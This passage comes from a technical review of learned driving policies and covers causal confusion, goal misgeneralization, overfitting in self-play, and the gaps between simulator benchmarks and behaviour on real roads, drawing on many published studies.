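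They support this with results from an earlier study that used the video game Grand Theft Auto V. One policy received the car's recent positions and the other did not:

| Measure | With history | Without history |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error on held-out recordings (perplexity) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance driven | 144.92 | 268.95 |
| Interventions | 2.94 | 1.30 |
| Collisions | 6.49 | 3.38 |

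The policy with more information predicted the demonstrations better but drove much worse. Testing on held-out recordings could not reveal the problem, because the misleading cue is as reliable in them as in the training recordings.

A car's own speed can be a misleading cue. If a recording takes ten samples a second, a 30-second wait at a red light produces 300 samples, and in 299 of them the right action is to stay still. A policy that stays stopped whenever its speed is zero is therefore almost always correct on these samples, but it never sets off. *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving* (2019) calls this the inertia problem and reports that it causes excessive stopping and difficulty restarting. A moving car can fail in the same way by holding its speed when the car ahead slows down.

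*Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) describes the more general copycat problem, in which a policy infers its previous action from recent observations and repeats it. To fix this, the paper proposes an adversarial training method, which worked well on six simulated control tasks when the policy received exact measurements but brought no significant improvement when it received camera images.

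De Haan and colleagues' own remedy first trains a single network while hiding random subsets of its inputs, so that it can act on any of the 2ⁿ subsets of n inputs. They then either run the policy with different subsets and keep the one that earns the highest return, or ask an expert what to do in the situations where the policy's actions differ most between subsets. The first option uses a reward to determine which inputs the policy should use, which cannot be determined from recordings alone.

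None of this work has produced a general fix. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026), a robotics paper from November, groups the inertia and copycat problems with several others and notes that each has needed its own fix. It adds that no one has shown that any of these fixes transfers from one case to another. The general alternative is to keep asking an expert during training, which is expensive.

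### Steering towards target points

Many driving policies in the CARLA simulator receive target points, locations on the intended route about 30 metres apart on average. *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Models* (Jaeger, Chitta and Geiger, 2023) investigates why imitation-trained policies with this input completed long routes when their steering errors should have compounded. It compares two versions of a policy called TransFuser, one trained with target points and the other with plain commands such as "turn right". In towns held out from training, the version with target points completed 84% of its routes on average and never strayed from them, while the version with commands completed 56% and strayed 0.86 times per kilometre.

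When a car was forced out of its lane, its planned path bent towards the nearest target point. The expert in the training data always drove through these points, so steering towards them worked reliably in training. This brings a drifting car back to the lane centre when the next point is close, but if the point lies beyond a bend, the car cuts the corner and enters the opposing lane. In one such case, TransFuser's own map of the road was quite accurate, but the planned path did not follow it.

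Jaeger and colleagues suspected that the problem came from a step that averaged the scene information, which discarded where things were. They replaced it with a transformer decoder, which keeps the locations. Route completion rose from 84% to 93%, and collisions with static objects fell from 1.04 to 0.55 per kilometre. Adding training images from shifted and rotated viewpoints, which teach the model to recover without target points, cut these collisions to 0.10 per kilometre.

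The shortcut persisted after these changes. In *LEAD* (2025), presented at the CVPR computer-vision conference in 2026, Nguyen, Fauth and colleagues started from the improved policy and still found two common failures. If the target point was far away or in an unusual place, such as behind the car in a roundabout, the policy failed to plan a coherent path. If the point was in the next lane or inside an obstacle, the policy became "goal-fixated" and steered hard towards it, ignoring the traffic and obstacles around it. Both failures occurred even in clear weather on open roads with little traffic.

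They identified two causes. A single target point does not specify a manoeuvre such as a lane change, so the network can head straight for the point instead of working out the manoeuvre. The network also received the point in a small final stage that adjusted the steering but not the speed. When the car was off the route, it therefore turned sharply towards the point at an unsuitable speed.

Nguyen and colleagues made three changes in turn. The score is the percentage of the route completed, multiplied by a penalty factor for infractions:

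| Change | Longest6 v2 (long routes) | Bench2Drive (short routes) |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations from an expert that reacts only to what the policy can perceive | 22.5 → 34.1 | 83.6 → 84.9 |
| Target point processed together with the scene | 34.1 → 40.7 | 84.9 → 87.3 |
| Three target points instead of one | 40.7 → 42.1 | 87.3 → 89.3 |

Only the second and third changes deal with target points, and their gains are an imprecise measure of the policy's fixation on those points. Most of the gain from the second came from fixing the incoherent paths. On the long routes, the gain from the third is smaller than the variation between training runs. The changes also made cars leave their routes more often, because the policy no longer pulled them back towards the next target point. With more data, more sensors and a larger network, the final policy scored 95 on Bench2Drive and 62 on Longest6 v2.

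### Three training stages and 91% dropout

KE:SAI's *Learning to Drive in a Day* (2026), published in November by a research organisation that employs several of the same researchers, tackles the target-point and copycat shortcuts together. The policy has 68 million parameters and learns from about 1,800 hours of recorded driving, entirely by imitation. The recipe withholds the tempting inputs until the network has learned to manage without them:

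1. In pretraining, the network learns only to perceive the scene, including the road layout and the positions of other road users.
2. In midtraining, a planner receives the car's speed and learns general driving without target points.
3. In posttraining, the planner also receives points 40, 60 and 80 metres ahead, while the part of the network that perceives the scene stays fixed.

Even in the third stage, training drops each target point with a probability of 91%. All three are missing in 0.91³, or about 75%, of the samples, so the planner must still rely on the camera. It then uses the points mainly to resolve ambiguity, such as which branch of a fork to take.

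At a fork, the recordings contain several correct paths, and a planner trained without target points to minimise its average error would steer between them. KE:SAI therefore uses a diffusion planner, which can learn the separate paths and choose one. The policy also receives a camera image from one second earlier so that it can judge how other vehicles are moving. Together with the current image, this reveals the car's own motion, so the copycat cue is still available. The training stages only ensure that the network learns to interpret the scene first.

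With the same compute, adding target points only at the end worked better than supplying them from the start. This comparison is the most direct evidence for the staged approach. The finished policy also outperformed NVIDIA's Alpamayo 1 and 1.5 in the AlpaSim simulator and matched the best comparable imitation-trained policies across six benchmarks. Those results also depend on the data and the network design, so they do not measure how much of either shortcut remains.

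### Whether reinforcement learning removes shortcuts

Reinforcement learning should discourage some of these habits. A car that stays stopped at a green light earns no reward for progress, and one that cuts a corner and hits the kerb is penalized. But training can only penalize mistakes that occur in the simulator. If every target point there lies in a lane, the policy never learns how to handle one off the road. Some rewards even encourage the car to drive toward target points. The self-play system from Tartu, for instance, rewards the car for each waypoint it reaches.

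In *Seeing is not Believing*, Ding, Shi and colleagues (2023) tested reinforcement learning by planting misleading correlations in four CARLA tasks. In one, the amount of traffic was correlated with whether it was day or night. They trained agents with soft actor-critic, a standard method, and then broke the correlations. On a scale where reward under training conditions is 1.00, the agents' reward fell to 0.56 in the day-and-night task and to 0.13, 0.63 and 0.81 in the others. Agents trained with random noise added to their observations, a common way to make policies robust, earned between 0.13 and 0.60.

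Ding and colleagues' remedy alters the stored experience. It replaces the value of one feature in a situation with the value from an otherwise similar situation, and a learned model predicts what would have happened next. This breaks correlations such as the one between brightness and traffic, and it restored the reward to between 0.99 and 1.04. They tested it only on short lists of measurements, not on camera images. Their experiment shows that driving agents trained by reinforcement learning can learn shortcuts, but a fall in reward could mean either that an agent pursued a wrong goal or that it simply drove badly.

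An agent can also create a misleading cue through its own behaviour. *Bad Habits* (Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek, 2023) demonstrates this in a T-shaped maze where a green or purple signal at the start shows which of two exits is correct. Once the agent always takes one path after green and another after purple, it can infer the colour from its position and no longer needs to remember the signal. If a patch of ice then pushes it from one path to the other, it goes to the wrong exit. Similarly, a car that always moves into the left lane before a left turn could learn to turn left whenever it is in that lane, even when roadworks have forced it there.

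PPO, which learns only from the current policy's attempts, failed this test. Deep Q-learning, which also learns from stored attempts by earlier policies, passed with a memory of 100,000 steps but got worse with 10,000. Replacing 20% of the actions with random ones protected PPO in this maze, but random actions were not enough in another. Suau and colleagues tested only small grid worlds and leave open how often the problem occurs in realistic settings. GRPO, the default method in NVIDIA's AlpaGym, also learns from the current policy's attempts, so it may be vulnerable in the same way.

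Reinforcement learning has also produced shortcuts in language-model agents. *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) describes agents that learned to search the web for factual questions and run Python code for mathematical ones. In training, the factual questions included a pair of answer tags. When the researchers added these tags to a mathematical question, the agent searched the web.

However, Charraut, Jaeger and colleagues report in *Announcing OpenGigaflow* that agents trained purely by self-play on CARLA maps come close to the best results on planning benchmarks they never trained on, whereas imitation-trained planners struggle with new scenarios. Varied training, which the next section covers, probably removes many accidental cues. But a high average score does not rule out a particular shortcut, because the cue behind it may also hold in the benchmark.

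A better check is to deliberately make the suspected cue unreliable. *ReCCoVER* (2022) does this with trained policies by building alternative environments in which a learned correlation no longer holds, then measuring the effect. In a taxi game and a simple traffic grid, it found situations where relying on the wrong feature hurt performance, and it proposed other features for the policy to use. The equivalent test for a driving policy would be to move a target point off the road. None of the studies above ran such a test on a driving policy trained by reinforcement learning.

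### Whether a shortcut is a goal

Under either definition, an agent can have a "goal" without having a destination in mind. Shah and colleagues say explicitly that a model needs no internal representation of a goal and no desire to pursue it. Langosco and colleagues use "goal" to describe goal-directed behaviour, and accept that more than one goal may fit what they observed. They originally called the problem "objective robustness failure".

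Describing the agent as having a goal helps predict what it will do next. An agent with a wrong goal will find its way around obstacles and reach the wrong place from new starting points, so it can do more harm than a confused one. However, "go right" could be described as a reflex, and the term "shortcut" requires fewer assumptions than "goal". Langosco and colleagues point out the similarity to image classifiers and other models that rely on unreliable features.

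The driving shortcuts only partly meet this standard. The CoinRun agent still avoided enemies while heading to the wrong place, but the policy in *LEAD* ignored hazards while heading to the target point, so it had lost skill as well as the intended goal. Another shortcut, holding the current speed, is not directed at any outcome. Other failures plainly show a lack of skill. In a CARLA test summarised in KE:SAI's *Talks*, leading policies repeated memorised manoeuvres around obstacles and ignored new kinds of obstacle.

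Even the term "causal confusion" is disputed. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* cites earlier work that rejected the term and attributed the problem to covariate shift, in which a policy's own actions lead it into situations that the recordings do not cover. Examples of recovery, such as the shifted viewpoints used by Jaeger and colleagues, are a remedy for covariate shift, while hiding or breaking the cue, as KE:SAI did with dropout, is a remedy for causal confusion. Both remedies helped, so each explanation may be partly right.

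### Feedback from a language model

Someone has to suspect a misleading cue before they can separate it from the goal. In *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization*, Nait El Barj and Sautory (2024) used a language model, GPT-4 Turbo, to look for such cues in the cheese maze. They trained an agent with the normal reward for two-thirds of 75 million steps, then showed 300 of its runs to GPT-4 and asked how the training might fail to carry over. In 80% of the queries, GPT-4 pointed out that the cheese and its location were impossible to tell apart.

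The researchers then ran the agent in mazes with the cheese in random places and had GPT-4 compare 1,800 pairs of runs. GPT-4 tended to favour whichever run came second, so they presented each pair in both orders and averaged the answers. They trained a reward model on these preferences, then finished training the agent in the original mazes with the learned reward instead of the normal one.

The region where the cheese could appear in training had ten possible sizes. The method improved results in the random mazes for seven of these sizes and made no difference for the other three. It did not reduce performance in the training mazes. The largest gain came at size 4. The method did not help at size 1, where the cheese was always in the corner, because rewarding the agent for reaching the cheese was the same as rewarding it for reaching the corner in every training maze.

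GPT-4 could solve only 10% of the mazes, but it judged correctly in 77% of cases whether a run reached the cheese. Nait El Barj and Sautory see this as a promising sign that a model can supervise tasks it cannot do. The 77% is less impressive than it looks, because half the runs in that test reached the cheese and guessing would have been right about 50% of the time.

The method also needs test mazes with the cheese in other places. A developer who has such mazes and a correct reward could train the agent in them instead, as Langosco and colleagues did. Nait El Barj and Sautory designed the method for cases where the developer cannot change the training environment or has no reward for the new one. For driving, GPT-4's first task may be more useful, because it could alert a developer to a misleading cue that nobody had suspected. In the paper's example, however, GPT-4 lists eight possible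 weaknesses, and the developer would still have to find out which are real.

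## Overfitting to the maps, physics and traffic seen in training

A policy can have a sound reward and the right goal and still drive badly in places where it never trained. Researchers measure this weakness with the generalization gap:

generalization gap = average score under training conditions − average score under held-out conditions

If a policy completes 98% of its drives on the training maps and 70% on new ones, the gap is 28 percentage points. A small gap is good only if the scores are high, since a policy that never moves scores 0 everywhere and so has no gap. The held-out conditions should also be about as difficult as the training ones, or the gap will partly measure the difference in difficulty.

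For years, researchers commonly trained and tested game-playing agents on the same levels, which hid overfitting. Cobbe and colleagues (2019) measured it in CoinRun, the platform game from the previous section, by training agents on limited sets of program-generated levels and testing them on new ones. The agents overfitted even when trained on thousands of levels.

A policy trained in a driving simulation can overfit to the road layouts, to how the simulated car responds to its controls, or to how the other drivers behave. Each of these can be held out for testing, and a test that changes only the roads will not detect overfitting to the other drivers.

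### Ten maps or fifty thousand

In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (June 2026), Cornelisse and colleagues trained policies by self-play on 10 to 50,000 maps from Waymo's Open Motion Dataset, a public collection of nine-second traffic recordings. Each recording supplied a road layout, starting positions and destinations. The reward was 1 for reaching the destination and −1 for hitting something or leaving the road.

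The table gives results for the 200 most interactive of 10,000 held-out scenes. The policy controlled one car, and everyone else repeated their recorded movements. A drive scored 1 if the car reached its destination without colliding or leaving the road, and 0 otherwise.

| Training maps | Average score | At-fault collisions |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.312 | 46.2% |
| 100 | 0.598 | 29.9% |
| 1,000 | 0.868 | 7.6% |
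| 10,000 | 0.891 | 4.1% |
| 50,000 | 0.908 | 4.9% |

The reward and test scenes were the same in every row, so the low scores in the top rows come from too little variety in training. Most of the improvement came by 1,000 maps. Training on fifty times as many maps added only 0.04 to the score, and the difference in at-fault collisions between the last two rows is within the margin of error. Each map had its own starting positions and destinations, so the experiment does not separate the effect of new roads from that of new situations.

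The variety of situations in training may matter more than the number of maps. GIGAFLOW, the self-play system that the Tartu team took as its model, trained on only eight maps with a total of 136 km of road. *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) reports that it still drove well on maps of real streets it had never seen. Its simulator randomly stretches, shears, flips and reflects the maps, and gives vehicles starting points and destinations anywhere on them. One map can therefore produce a very wide variety of encounters, while a nine-second Waymo scene always begins in the same way.

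*TerraZero* (Wu, Rangesh and colleagues, 2026) provides further evidence that a few maps can be enough. It describes a self-play system from the vehicle-software company Applied Intuition that also uses random starting positions and destinations. The team trained five policies on different sources of maps and tested each on Waymo's maps and on four cities from nuPlan, a planning benchmark built from recorded drives. One policy trained on five synthetic CARLA towns, and another on hundreds of thousands of Waymo scenes. All five policies averaged between 0.722 and 0.740 on a safety score from 0 to 1.

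One of the test cities was Singapore, where traffic keeps to the left. A policy trained only on American cities scored 0.747 there for realism, which measures how closely simulated traffic resembles recorded traffic. A policy whose training included Singapore scored 0.748. The policies receive a description of the lanes instead of camera images, so following the lanes is probably enough to keep them on the correct side. Each score comes from only about 100 scenes, which is enough for a rough comparison but could miss small differences.

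### Brakes, steering and tyres

The designers of a simulator must also decide how a car responds to its controls. Many use the kinematic bicycle model, which treats the car as one front wheel and one rear wheel:

turning rate = v tan(δ) / L

Here v is the speed, δ the angle of the front wheel and L the distance between the front and rear axles. The formula doesn't include tyre grip. At 20 m/s, with L at 2.8 metres and the wheel turned by 0.1 radians (about 6 degrees), the simulated car accelerates sideways at 14 m/s². Ordinary road tyres would slide well before that. A policy trained in such a simulator could learn to take bends faster than a real car can, unless the reward or a limit on the controls prevents it.

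Braking raises the same problem. Suppose the simulated road is always dry and a car can brake at 7.8 m/s². From 15 metres per second (54 km/h), it stops in about 14 metres, so a policy rewarded for progress may learn to start braking 14 metres before an obstacle. On a wet road with half the grip, stopping takes 29 metres. The car would hit the obstacle at about 38 km/h, even though it never did so in training.

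The usual remedy is domain randomisation, in which the simulator draws new physical properties for each episode. TerraZero draws four multipliers for each vehicle, which scale its throttle response, its steering response, and its limits on acceleration and speed. It also varies vehicle size, from compact cars to buses. GIGAFLOW adds random noise to the vehicle's measured state and movements, and uses a single network to control vehicles as different as trucks and bicycles.

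In both systems, the policy receives its own vehicle's properties as inputs. In the braking example, a policy that receives the grip as an input can wait until 14 metres to brake on a dry road, whereas a policy without that input has to start braking 29 metres away on every road to be safe on the wet ones. On a real road, however, the vehicle would have to estimate the grip, and a wrong estimate would bring back the original problem.

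There is little direct evidence about how much randomisation helps. Wu and colleagues credit it for their policies' success in new cities, but all five policies trained with it, so the comparison cannot isolate its effect. They also acknowledge that randomisation does not fully resolve differences in tyre friction and suspension. Planning benchmarks provide little evidence about how well policies handle different physics. In nuPlan, for example, the same standard controller carries out every planner's decisions, so a high score does not show that a policy can cope with worn brakes.

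### Conventions among copies

Self-play raises a different problem, because the other drivers change along with the policy. Suppose two cars meet in a narrow street and can pass safely if both move to their own right or both move to their own left. Each earns 1 for getting past and −1 for a crash, as in the reward used by Cornelisse and colleagues. If a share p of the copies move right, then the expected rewards are

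moving right: p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1

moving left: (1 − p) − p = 1 − 2p

When the probability p of moving right is 0.5, moving left and moving right are equally good. If chance pushes p to 0.51, moving right becomes slightly better, so training makes it more common, which increases its advantage until every copy moves right. If p falls to 0.49, the same process leads every copy to move left. Both outcomes earn the full reward, and nothing in the reward favours the side people use. A policy that settles on the left would do very well in self-play but crash into a human who moves right.

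Drivers face many choices like this, such as who goes first at a junction and how small a gap to accept when merging. In a mild example, the Tartu policies tend to give way to cars from side roads. Cornelisse and colleagues point out that, without further constraints in the reward, a policy might even learn to reach its destination by driving in reverse or on the wrong side of the road.

More training on the same reward does not solve this, because the policy already gets the maximum reward. Designers can add reward terms for human conventions, but they would have to know and formulate them all. They can instead train the policy to stay close to recorded human driving, or vary the other drivers so much that no single convention works with all of them.

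### Half an hour of human driving

Cornelisse and colleagues tested the first alternative. They began by training a small network, called the anchor, to imitate human driving in 200 recorded scenes, or 30 minutes in total. They then froze the anchor and trained a new policy from scratch by self-play, with an added penalty for differing from the anchor. Training minimises

L = L_PPO + λ · mean[D_KL(τ ‖ π)]

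L_PPO is the usual loss of the PPO learning method, τ is the anchor, π is the policy, and λ, set to 0.075, controls the strength of the penalty. D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ:

D_KL(τ ‖ π) = Σ τ(a) log[τ(a) / π(a)]

The sum runs over all actions a. Suppose the anchor gives way at a junction 90% of the time and goes first the other 10%. A policy with the same probabilities has a divergence of 0. If the policy gives way only 10% of the time, the divergence is about 1.8, and at 0.1% it is about 5.9. The penalty is therefore heaviest when the policy has almost stopped doing something that people often do. Training applies the penalty in the situations the policy itself gets into, which may not appear in any recording.

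The team compared the resulting policies on 10,000 random held-out scenes with replayed human traffic:

| Measure | No human data | 30 minutes | 30 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| At-fault collisions | 2.1% | 0.7% | 0.8% |
| All collisions | 2.7% | 2.0% | 1.4% |
| Leaving the road | 0.6% | 1.4% | 1.1% |
| Average score | 0.967 | 0.968 | 0.976 |

Anchoring the policy to half an hour of recordings cut at-fault collisions by two-thirds, and using 60 times as much data did not reduce them further. But the policy also left the road more than twice as often, seemingly because of the anchor, so the average score hardly changed.

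The trade-off may still be worthwhile, because the remaining collisions were much milder. In a separate severity analysis, the unregularised policy had 213 at-fault collisions, of which 23.3% (about 50) changed the car's speed by more than 15 mph. A regularised policy had 62, of which 2.0% (about one) exceeded that threshold. The analysis did not cover harm from leaving the road.

The regularised policies also took longer to reach their destination, averaging 6.4 seconds compared with 3.8 seconds without the penalty. The unregularised policies were faster partly because discounting makes an early reward worth more. The regularised policies also kept longer distances and gave way more readily.

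The anchor drove poorly on its own, with an average score of only 0.371. SMART, a model trained by imitation on the same 30 minutes of data, scored 0.379 and caused collisions in 12.5% of scenes. Evidently, most of the driving skill came from self-play, and the recordings mainly helped to choose between ways of driving that earned equal reward.

### Human traffic that cannot react

The replayed drivers in these tests do not react, so they may hit the tested car from behind after it slows down. Cornelisse and colleagues therefore count a collision as at-fault only if the other vehicle is in front and the tested car is moving towards it. Some of these collisions may still be unfair to count against the tested car, since a replayed driver can cut in so sharply that no car could avoid it. A real driver might also have braked when the tested car pulled out.

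Replays also hide some faults. Real people may hesitate or change their minds when a car behaves oddly, but a replayed driver does not react. The test can therefore show whether the car avoids recorded traffic, but not whether a person could negotiate with it.

A policy can also overfit to replayed traffic. Policies the team trained against replayed humans caused collisions in 0.2 to 0.3% of scenes with replayed humans, but in 0.8 to 1.2% of scenes with copies of themselves. Agents trained through self-play had partners that kept changing, which may have made them more adaptable.

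*SPACER* (Chang, Rangesh and colleagues, 2025) used a much larger anchor, a traffic model trained by imitation on the full Waymo dataset. This model received the whole scene as input, whereas each self-play agent observed only its surroundings. The self-play policy had about 65,000 parameters, a fiftieth as many as the traffic model. *SPACER* added a divergence penalty and an extra reward for actions to which the traffic model assigned high probability. The penalty reversed the order of the two distributions, so it was heaviest for actions that the traffic model almost never took.

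On Waymo's test of realism, the score rose from 0.710 for plain self-play to 0.741, compared with 0.766 for the best imitation-trained model. Most of the gain came from the divergence penalty, and the extra reward had little effect on its own. A weak anchor was again nearly as good as a strong one. The policy reached about 0.73 even when the anchor was a small traffic model that scored 0.64 for realism.

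Safety improved much less. Wu and colleagues report collision rates of 0.036 for SPACeR and 0.038 for plain self-play. But the policy controlled every vehicle in that test, so the result is weak evidence about whether SPACeR reduces collisions with human drivers. Cornelisse and colleagues' results are better evidence on this, despite the limits of replayed traffic.

The realism score also has faults. In one scene, the recorded driver turned into a car park while the SPACeR agent drove straight on. The agent stayed on the road but received a low map score because it didn't turn as the human did. Chang and colleagues also note that when sensor errors make a recorded car appear to crash, agents that repeat the crash score better than those that avoid it. In Cornelisse and colleagues' comparison, the imitation-trained model had the highest realism but caused more collisions than their regularised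 policies.

### More traffic types, fewer good scores

The behaviour benchmark in *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (May 2026) tests policies in several kinds of traffic, most of which react to the car being tested. One is the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), a set of rules that keeps each car in its lane and at a safe distance from the car ahead. Others include an imitation-trained model, replayed human driving, and self-play agents with cautious or aggressive reward weights. The benchmark uses 1,000 interactive scenes from Waymo's dataset and scores each drive from 0 to 100. A drive scores 0 if the policy causes a collision, leaves the road or misses its destination. Otherwise, the score depends on comfort and lane-keeping.

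| Other traffic | Self-play policy | Rule-based planner |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play policy | 59.5 | 29.2 |
| Imitation-trained model | 47.2 | 30.4 |
| IDM | 45.1 | 24.1 |
| Cautious self-play agents | 40.1 | 8.4 |
| Replayed humans | 37.1 | 20.7 |

The self-play policy did best when the other cars were driven by the type of policy it had trained with. The decline in the other rows may partly reflect harder traffic, because the rule-based planner, which had no training partners to overfit to, also scored worse with IDM cars and replayed humans than with self-play cars.

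The collision figures are harder to explain that way. The self-play policy caused almost no collisions with other self-play agents throughout training. Among IDM cars, its collision rate was about ten times as high, and longer self-play training did not steadily reduce it, even after 100 billion steps. A more detailed reward, with terms for comfort and lane-keeping, produced an even larger difference between the two rates.

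The benchmark also tests a hybrid in which a rule-based planner proposes 15 paths and the learned policy takes over only when none is acceptable. It scored 57.1 with IDM traffic and 52.4 with replayed humans, but still did best with self-play traffic, at 74.0. With cautious traffic, it was no better than the learned policy alone.

Cornelisse and colleagues measured a smaller gap for traffic. On their random scenes, a policy trained by plain self-play caused collisions about 1.5 percentage points more often with replayed humans than with copies of itself. The 30-minute anchor reduced the difference to about 0.2 points. The benchmark's scenes are much more crowded, and its score also penalizes poor comfort and lane-keeping, so the two sets of results are compatible.

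### What variety achieved

GIGAFLOW deals with private conventions by giving its agents random reward weights, as the Tartu system does. Some drive cautiously, others are likely to run red lights, and a few will drive against traffic. An agent can't see the others' weights or destinations, so it can't assume that an approaching car will follow any particular convention. Cornelisse and colleagues object that this approach needed nine separately tuned reward terms, whereas their own reward scores only two outcomes.

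GIGAFLOW's largest policies drove 1.6 billion km in simulation, equal to about 9,500 years of driving, in under ten days on a single machine with eight graphics processors. At the published rate of less than $5 per million km, this training cost no more than about $8,000. A single policy, trained without any recordings of human driving, outperformed the specialised planners on three benchmarks: CARLA, nuPlan and Waymax (a simulator for Waymo's recordings).

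Cusumano-Towner and colleagues examined every collision in nuPlan and Waymax. There were 15 collisions in 1,118 nuPlan scenes. They attributed nine to faulty starting positions or sensor noise, four to pedestrians who walked into the car and two to other drivers who ran red lights. There were 187 collisions in 44,097 Waymax scenes, and they judged five of these to be avoidable and the policy's fault. They assigned the blame themselves, but the raw collision rates were also low.

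Later systems have scored slightly higher on nuPlan, after training that more closely resembles the test. *DriveZero* (2026), from the Chinese carmaker Xiaomi, trained its driving policy by reinforcement learning in more than 900,000 nuPlan scenes, half with replayed traffic and half with IDM traffic. TerraZero trained on nuPlan maps with a mixture of self-play agents, IDM cars and other scripted road users. All scores below are from Val14, a widely used set of nuPlan scenes, run with reactive IDM traffic.

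| Planner | Trained on nuPlan maps | Trained with IDM traffic | Score out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play policy from *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* | Yes | No | 67.2 |
| Rule-based planner | Not trained by reinforcement learning | Not trained by reinforcement learning | 92.1 |
| GIGAFLOW | No | No | 93.8 |
| TerraZero | Yes | Yes | 94.2 |
| DriveZero | Yes | Yes | 94.3 |

GIGAFLOW's result is the best evidence of generalization in the table because both the maps and the traffic were new to it. Its CARLA result is weaker evidence of it because its training maps were variants of CARLA's. OpenGigaflow also achieved strong results on benchmarks it never trained on (see the previous section), which is further evidence of generalization.

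The self-play policy in the first row shows that removing human data alone does not produce a robust driver. It trained on the right maps but scored 27 points lower than GIGAFLOW, partly because it drove uncomfortably and came too close to other cars. Its simple reward, uniform training partners and smaller training budget could all have contributed.

TerraZero's best result is on InterPlan, which adds hazards such as roadworks, crashed vehicles and jaywalking pedestrians to nuPlan scenes. It scored 70.9, compared with 63.7 for the best earlier planner and 42.1 for the self-play policy from *Beyond Self-Play and Scale*. TerraZero's training simulator generates the same kinds of hazards, and Wu and colleagues say that InterPlan's scenes resemble ones the policy has already practised. The result is good evidence that practising rare hazards in simulation helps, but it doesn't show how TerraZero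 would handle a hazard that its simulator doesn't generate.

The team also adjusted the policy's inputs for each benchmark, so its settings were not identical in every test. TerraZero receives reward weights and vehicle properties as inputs, which lets a developer make it more cautious or assertive without retraining.

### What the benchmarks leave out

A planner can score well on Val14 without much interaction with other cars. The rule-based planner in the table scores 92, even though it mostly follows its lane and checks for collisions, and cannot change lanes. The other cars are predictable, and each scene lasts only about 15 seconds. *DriveZero* reports that adding self-play traffic to its training helped only slightly on nuPlan, which it attributes to the benchmark's IDM cars. Xiaomi's team still chose self-play training for the version it uses on real roads, because it expects policy-controlled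 cars to interact more naturally.

Developers can overfit to a benchmark even without training a model. SPDM, another rule-based planner, considers a set number of candidate paths at each step. With 15 candidates, it scores 92.3 on Val14 and 42.0 on InterPlan. With 60, it scores 91.6 and 63.7. A developer who chose between these settings by Val14 score would pick 15, gaining 0.7 points on Val14 but losing more than 21 on InterPlan's harder scenes.

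The scoring rules also have gaps. nuPlan does not penalize red-light violations, but it rewards progress and penalizes hard braking, so running a red light can raise a planner's score. CARLA penalizes the same violation almost as heavily as a collision. The behaviour benchmark does not yet include traffic lights or stop signs. None of these rules measures whether the car's behaviour would confuse a human driver.

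Claims that a policy drives "better than a human" can also be misleading. DriveZero's policy beats the recorded human drives on nuPlan, but in the tests with reactive traffic, the human's path is a replay that cannot adjust when the IDM cars move to places where the human never saw them. On Val14, the replay scores 80.3 with reactive traffic and 93.5 with the original traffic. DriveZero scores 95.2 with the original traffic, a much narrower lead than it has with reactive traffic.

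Most of these policies also receive a nearly complete description of the scene, including the positions and speeds of nearby vehicles and the shape of the road. A real car has to estimate these from its sensors, so a policy that handles new maps and traffic may still fail when a camera-based system misses a pedestrian or misreads a lane.

Xiong, Li and colleagues (*TerraTransfer*, 2026) adapted a TerraZero policy to camera input without training it on human driving. They froze the policy and replaced the parts that read the road and the other vehicles with an image network. They trained this network on 1.83 million pairs of images and scene descriptions, so that the camera version would give each action the same probability as the original policy did. They also trained it to treat two scenes, such as two junctions, as similar when the original did.

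The camera policy was trained on nuPlan images and tested in HUGSIM, a closed-loop simulator that renders reconstructions of real streets from a different dataset. It performed as well as or better than earlier camera-based systems, and nearly as well as the policy it had learned to imitate. Two parts of the HUGSIM score require a planned path, which this policy does not produce, so the team calculated them from the car's actual movements. This makes the comparison with other systems slightly uneven.

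*DriveZero* also trained a camera-based planner to copy the paths of its reinforcement-learning policy. With additional simulated scenes, this planner scored 95.3 on NAVSIM, half a point above the human drivers. It chooses among candidate paths using a network trained to predict the parts of the NAVSIM score, so the benchmark was also a training target. The planner scored 46.6 on HUGSIM, where it had no specific training and its own driving affected the situations it faced next. This was the best published result on HUGSIM. The two benchmarks use different scales, so the drop does not measure the generalization gap.

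## Whether simulator scores predict behaviour on the road

Nearly all the scores in the previous sections come from recordings or simulators, and a bad policy can score well in both. The score may not count the fault, as NAVSIM's first version does not count driving against traffic. The test may never put the car in the situation where it fails. The simulator may allow something impossible on a real street. Developers may also have tuned the policy to the test scenes.

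### A swerve that beats slowing down

The simplest open-loop test measures the average distance between the path a policy plans and the path a human drove. KE:SAI's *Making Progress Measurable* (2026) shows that this test can score a dangerous plan above a safe one. In its example, the human drives at 100 km/h. One plan stays in the lane but slows safely to 70 km/h, while another keeps the speed but swerves 1.8 metres to the right, off the road. The swerving plan scores better because it stays closer to the human's position over time.

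The slower car falls behind the recording by 30 km/h, or 8.33 metres every second. Measured every half second for four seconds, its average error is

8.33 × (0.5 + 1 + 1.5 + … + 4) / 8 = 8.33 × 2.25 = 18.75 metres

The swerving car leaves the road, yet its average error is only 0.90 metres, about one-twentieth of the slower car's. A simplified NAVSIM score ranks the two plans correctly, with 0.70 for slowing down and 0 for swerving.

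*Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compares published results for planners that had learned from recorded drives. Seven of the planners had both an average distance error and a closed-loop driving score from CARLA. The rank correlation between the two was −0.36, where −1 would mean that smaller errors always went with better driving. With only seven planners, that correlation could easily be chance. The planner with the smallest error had the second-worst driving score.

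The NAVSIM score did much better, with a rank correlation of 0.90 with the CARLA score across eight planners. Much of this correlation comes from three older planners that did worst on both tests. Among the five with the highest NAVSIM scores, which are the ones a developer would be choosing between, the correlation is only 0.6. One of these five, SafeDrive, had the best collision score of all eight planners and came third on NAVSIM but fifth in CARLA. Wang and colleagues attribute its lower CARLA rank to penalties for driving too slowly. This explanation is doubtful because, by their own description, the version of the CARLA score they used reports slow driving separately.

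### What each test can detect

| Test | After the first plan | Other road users | Can detect | Tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from a recording | Nothing happens | Recorded | Large departures from the human's path | Small but dangerous departures |
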